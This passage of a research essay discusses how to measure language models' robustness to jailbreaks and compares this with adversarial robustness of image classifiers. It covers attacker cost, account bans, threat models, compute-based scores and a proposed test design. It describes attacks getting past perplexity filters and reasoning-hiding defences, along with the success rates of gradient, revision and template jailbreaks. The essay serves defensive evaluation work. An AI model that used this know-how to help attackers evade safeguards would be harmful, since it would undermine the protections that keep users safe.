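Hosting a model also lets the developer fix a weakness for every user at once. After the GTG-1002 campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company checks that jailbreaks found in earlier tests do not work on Astra.

OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts to see whether it also resists less familiar attacks. Half of the prompts come from an automated attacker that OpenAI did not use to produce training data. Astra refused a high share of them all, but the prompts were written to beat OpenAI's earlier models, so the comparison with those models favours Astra.

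If the developer fixes each jailbreak after D days, the attacker has to keep paying to find a new one every D days. With weekly repairs and no change in difficulty, the accounts in the example would cost $64,000 a week for the automated search and $75 a week for the skilled person. Each repair may also make the next search harder.

But the developer must first notice the attack, and an attacker who triggers few flags leaves little evidence. Attackers also adapt to fixes. Anthropic replaced Claude's full reasoning with a coded reference to make copying harder, but it says Moonshot and DeepSeek both found ways to recover the reasoning. Anthropic then announced further defences.

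### Tests with bans switched off

Published tests do not show how much bans add to robustness. OpenAI's jailbreak tests for the Astra system card target the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections of the public service. In one of them, an automated attacker reads the model's replies and adjusts its strategy over several turns. OpenAI reports how often the model gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. The test does not include account bans, so the attacker needs only computing time to make more attempts.

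Anthropic's paid participants could continue after repeated refusals, and OpenAI exempted AISI's testers from bans. This makes sense when the aim is to find as many weaknesses as possible. But neither the Astra system card nor the published descriptions of Anthropic's and AISI's tests report how many attackers would have succeeded, or how much longer they would have taken, if they had been banned.

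Enforcement records cannot supply the missing figure. They describe attackers whom a company caught, and leave out those who escaped notice and those who gave up after a first ban. Even for GTG-1002, one of the best-documented cases, the public record does not show how many queries the operators sent, how many of those triggered a flag, or how many accounts they used, which are the three most important inputs to the formula.

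## Proposals for scoring images and language models on the same terms

Robustness scores for image and language models are hard to compare, partly because researchers disagree about which attacker to assume. Image researchers usually assume an attacker with full access to the model. Some language-model researchers prefer an attacker with less access or a fixed computing budget, and others would score a model by how much effort it takes to break.

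### Which attacker to assume

Jain and colleagues call white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal" for language models. They would rather test against an attacker who cannot inspect the language model or the filters around it, because companies keep these secret. They note that secrecy also protects some commercial image systems, such as Apple's Face ID. They would replace the limit on pixel changes with a limit on the attacker's computation, counted in model evaluations.

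One of their own defences may have some value even though it would fail a white-box test. A second model paraphrased each prompt before Vicuna-7B received it, which lowered the attack success rate from 79% to 5%, the same as with no attack. With full access to a paraphrasing model, the researchers could make it reproduce a chosen attack text exactly, but an outsider would probably find that much harder. However, the 5% comes from attacks prepared without the paraphraser, so it doesn't show how often a persistent outsider would succeed.

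The main weakness of Jain and colleagues' proposal is that it depends on text attacks continuing to require a lot of computation. They acknowledge that a much better search method would make language models about as easy to attack as image classifiers. Their perplexity filter held up against an attacker with full access in 2023, but Chen and colleagues later got past a similar filter on most requests.

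Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the twelve defences they retested, assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. They ask whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes. In their view, a defence may rely on the amount of computation an attack needs only if that amount is beyond current technology, as with good encryption. A defence that a cluster of graphics processors could break in 24 hours doesn't qualify. The budget that Jain and colleagues used, 513,000 model evaluations, falls far short of this standard. It would take less than two hours at the speed of Chen and colleagues' search, which used a model of similar size.

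But if nearly every defence fails against such an attacker, the test cannot distinguish a system that costs $50 to break from one that costs $50,000. Every real test limits the attacker's resources, and Nasr and colleagues stopped their search after 800 queries. The 24-hour example also fits an attacker with a copy of the system better than one who has to query a company's service, because extra processors don't allow more queries.

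Schwinn and colleagues compare the conditions in the two fields:

| | Earlier research, mainly on images | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Attack goals | Clear, such as a wrong label | Mixed up with disputed ideas of good behaviour |
| Attacks | Generally reliable | Currently weak |
| Test data | Standardised | Combines different ideas of harm |
| Access | Usually full, with published models | Often outside only, with secret models |
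| Limits on the input | Easy to enforce, but incomplete | None |
| Testing framework | Standardised | Varies between studies |

They want researchers to study smaller problems whose results are easy to check. A test could ask whether an attack makes a model use a slur, which software can detect more reliably than harmful advice. Developers could also train a model to reveal a key only after a particular hidden input. Testers would then know that a successful attack exists, as with the test cases that Carlini and colleagues built on GPT-2.

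Image attacks are easier to check than text attacks because researchers can remove the limit on changes to the picture, after which the attack should always succeed. Text attacks have no such limit.

Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that simplified tests may have little to do with real attacks. A real attacker also has to get past filters and user monitoring. Image defences that resisted small pixel changes have failed against simple colour changes, and people have got past most leading language models with easy rewordings that automated attacks had missed.

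In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models make robustness problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Without an agreed definition of harm or a limit on the attacker's prompts, researchers cannot easily use the methods that worked best for images, such as mathematical proofs and training against the worst permitted input.

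Rando and colleagues see two good reasons to study attacks, and want each paper to state which one motivates it. Researchers who want to expose a danger in a real system can accept a loose definition of harm. Those who want to understand robustness should choose a narrow, formal problem, as image researchers did with small pixel changes. They could, for example, study jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix.

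A company could object that it only needs to make harm unlikely, and that several imperfect defences together may do this without a formal definition of robustness. Rando and colleagues reply that complicated, secret systems prevent outsiders from testing them properly, which has led to serious security failures in other fields. Their warning is reasonable, but researchers can compare systems without a perfect definition of harm. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the full report behind FAR.AI's cost estimates, Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same 1,500 prepared attacks on several leading models and found that the cost of breaking them differed more than a hundredfold.

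The disagreement is partly about whether a score should judge the model itself or the service a company sells. Full-access scores are more useful for the first purpose and outside-access scores for the second, so a comparison between image and language models needs both.

### Scoring by the attacker's computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) score robustness by the computation an attack uses. An ordinary success rate counts an attack that works on the first attempt the same as one that works on the tenth. Traditional computer security instead measures a system's work factor, the effort needed to break it.

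They estimate that running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL arithmetic operations. They add up the operations for the target model, any model that helps the attacker, and the judge that checks for success. Let R(k) be the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds within k steps, and C(k) the average computation it has used per request by then. The main score is

the smallest C(k) for which R(k) ≥ 50%

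A higher score means that the model is more expensive to break. If the attack never reaches 50%, the score is infinite.

The researchers tested ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used two sets of harmful requests, allowed up to ten steps per request, and repeated each test ten times. One attack used gradients, another used a language model to revise failed prompts, and a third applied fixed templates. The table gives some of the results for the larger set, which has 200 requests. Each entry is the success rate within ten steps, followed by the computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions of operations.

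| Model | Gradients | Revision by a model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3 8B, before instruction training | 100% (59.3) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (9.2) |
| Tulu3 8B, after the first training stage | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52.4) |
| Tulu3 8B, after the final stage | 54% (503.6) | 79% (72.4) | 90% (25.7) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% (20.0) | 99% (15.5) | 99% (8.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (399.7) | 97% (38.9) | 94% (22.8) |
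| Qwen3 4B | 36% (not reached) | 98% (31.3) | 86% (21.2) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% (189.0) | 75% (44.8) | 83% (24.5) |

A single overall score would hide differences in robustness between training stages, attacks and kinds of harm. The final version of Tulu3 was easier to break than the version after the first training stage. Extra safety training made Qwen3 4B more robust to prompts revised by a model but less robust to the gradient attack, perhaps because that training used only natural-language attacks. For Qwen3 4B, the effort needed to reach 50% with templates differed about fivefold between kinds of harm.

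The gradient attack also worked less well when the attacker prepared it on another model. Attacks prepared on Qwen2.5 0.5B succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3 8B, and more computation barely raised that figure. (One part of the paper names a different source model.)

One weakness of the scores is that the gradient attack tried at most 1,280 candidate texts per request, about 0.5% of the 256,000 in the standard version. A result of "not reached" is therefore only weak evidence that a patient attacker would fail.

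A larger model also scores better simply because each attempt to break it takes more computation. Breaking Qwen2.5 7B with gradients took 20 times as much computation as breaking the 0.5B version, but the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. The fall in the attack success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is more robust.

The absolute figures are also doubtful. The researchers' formula implies that one check by their judge, an 8-billion-parameter model processing about 2,000 tokens, should take about 32 trillion operations, but some of the reported totals are below 10 trillion.

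Ehghaghi and colleagues didn't test images, commercial models or attacks adapted to a defence. Under AutoAttack, the leading CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on only about 26% of pictures. Because the attack never reaches 50%, the classifier's result on their main score would be infinite, and it would appear more robust than almost every language model in their table. Much of that advantage would come from the strict limit on changes to the picture. An undefended image classifier would score far worse than a language model, partly because image attacks are efficient.

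### Hours, money and cost per success

Measuring an attack by its computation leaves out human skill, which the UK AI Security Institute's expert hours capture. Timm and colleagues' results show how much that skill can matter. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas of harm. One experienced tester's attacks met that standard about 12 times as often as randomly selected ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 1,000 randomly selected attacks, 63 were universal on Grok and 18 on Gemini. Of the 500 that the tester put together, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini.

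The estimated costs of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini come from the random selection and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models, not as the actual price of an attack. They left out attacks that adapt to a system's replies because running these at scale would have cost too much, so readers can learn little about persistent attackers from the estimates.

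Expert hours are a poor common measure because automated attacks are better than people at fooling image classifiers. Money is more flexible, since an attacker can spend it on processors, queries, accounts or skilled staff, but a score based on money changes whenever prices do.

*TRACE* (2026) calculates the average cost per successful jailbreak as

average effort per request ÷ attack success rate

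and divides the result for a defended model by the result for the same model without the defence. A ratio of ten means that the defence makes each success ten times as expensive. Researchers could calculate the same ratio for an image classifier.

However, very different attacks can average the same number of queries per success. An attack that uses ten queries per request and succeeds half the time averages 20 queries per success, as does one that uses a single query per request and succeeds 5% of the time, but the first succeeds on ten times as many requests. The formula is also undefined when an attack never succeeds, although a tester can still report a minimum value, as Timm and colleagues did.

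*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) gives a successful attack less weight the more steps it took. This rewards systems that slow an attacker down, but a dangerous answer can do as much harm after 20 steps as after one.

Both fields would do better to report a curve showing how many attacks have succeeded at each level of effort. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends such curves for language models, with the severity of the harm reported separately. Image researchers already have the data for simple versions, such as PubDef's scores after 100 and 1,000 queries. A curve doesn't require an arbitrary threshold such as 50%, and it shows whether more effort would still help the attacker.

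### Six comparable tests

To separate the effect of access from other differences, researchers could test an image filter and a language model under the same three kinds of access. Both systems should do a similar job, such as blocking forbidden material. An attack on the image filter would succeed if it accepted a picture that people still recognised as forbidden. An attack on the language model would succeed if it produced a harmful answer that met a fixed standard of usefulness. These criteria would replace the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, which has no equivalent in text.

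| Attacker's access | Pictures | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The attacker can read the filter and use its gradients, but cannot change it | The attacker can read the language model and all its safeguard classifiers and use their gradients, but cannot change them |
| Outside only | The attacker submits pictures to the same filter and sees only whether it accepts them | The attacker sends prompts to the same system and sees only its replies |
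| Outside with enforcement | The service also compares queries, counts flags and closes accounts | The service also monitors conversations, counts flags and closes accounts |

RobustBench comes closest to the full-access image test, but it would have to let classifiers reject images. For text, researchers have run full-access tests only on open models and defences. A company could let outside testers work on its machines, where they could use the model's gradients without taking a copy of the model. Testing should include attacks by skilled people as well as automated searches. The testers could also plant a hidden input, as Schwinn and colleagues suggest, to check how good their search is.

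In the outside-only tests, attackers should be able to develop attacks on public models, then refine them with queries. Sitawarin and colleagues tested these two approaches separately on PubDef. For text, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* can test bare models and systems with added safeguards, and it compares each request with and without an attack, but it would need to allow more than one prompt. Anthropic's paid programmes allowed persistent attackers, but Anthropic has published no matching full-access test of the same classifiers.

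The enforcement tests need a control group. Researchers could randomly assign attackers to two copies of the same service, one that closes accounts after a fixed number of flags and one that never does. Attackers in both groups would have the same budget and could buy new accounts at a fixed price. The researchers should also report how many honest users lost their accounts.

Within each medium, all three tests should use the same version of the system, the same forbidden material and the same judge. All attackers should know how the defence works, so that changing their access doesn't also change what they know. The system should block the same share of harmless material each time, and developers shouldn't fix weaknesses until the test ends. A separate test could measure the effect of rapid repairs.

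Researchers should also report how each system does without an attack. In tests described in the 2025 review *SoK*, the open model Ministral-8B answered 55.2% of plain harmful requests but only 24.8% on average under attack, because many attacks stopped it from giving a useful harmful answer. Without the 55.2% figure, the model would look more robust than it is.

Let S(b) be the share of forbidden items that a system still blocks after the attacker has spent b dollars. Then

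gain from restricted access = S(b) with outside access − S(b) with full access

gain from enforcement = S(b) with enforcement − S(b) with outside access only

An attacker with full access can also use any attack available to an outsider. Researchers should therefore rerun successful outsider attacks in the full-access test and count them there as requiring the same resources.

Measuring change over time would require companies to keep old systems available. Schwinn and colleagues propose research services that offer fixed versions of commercial models for a guaranteed period. Researchers could then run the newest attacks on both old and new systems, as Croce and Hein did with AutoAttack on older image classifiers.
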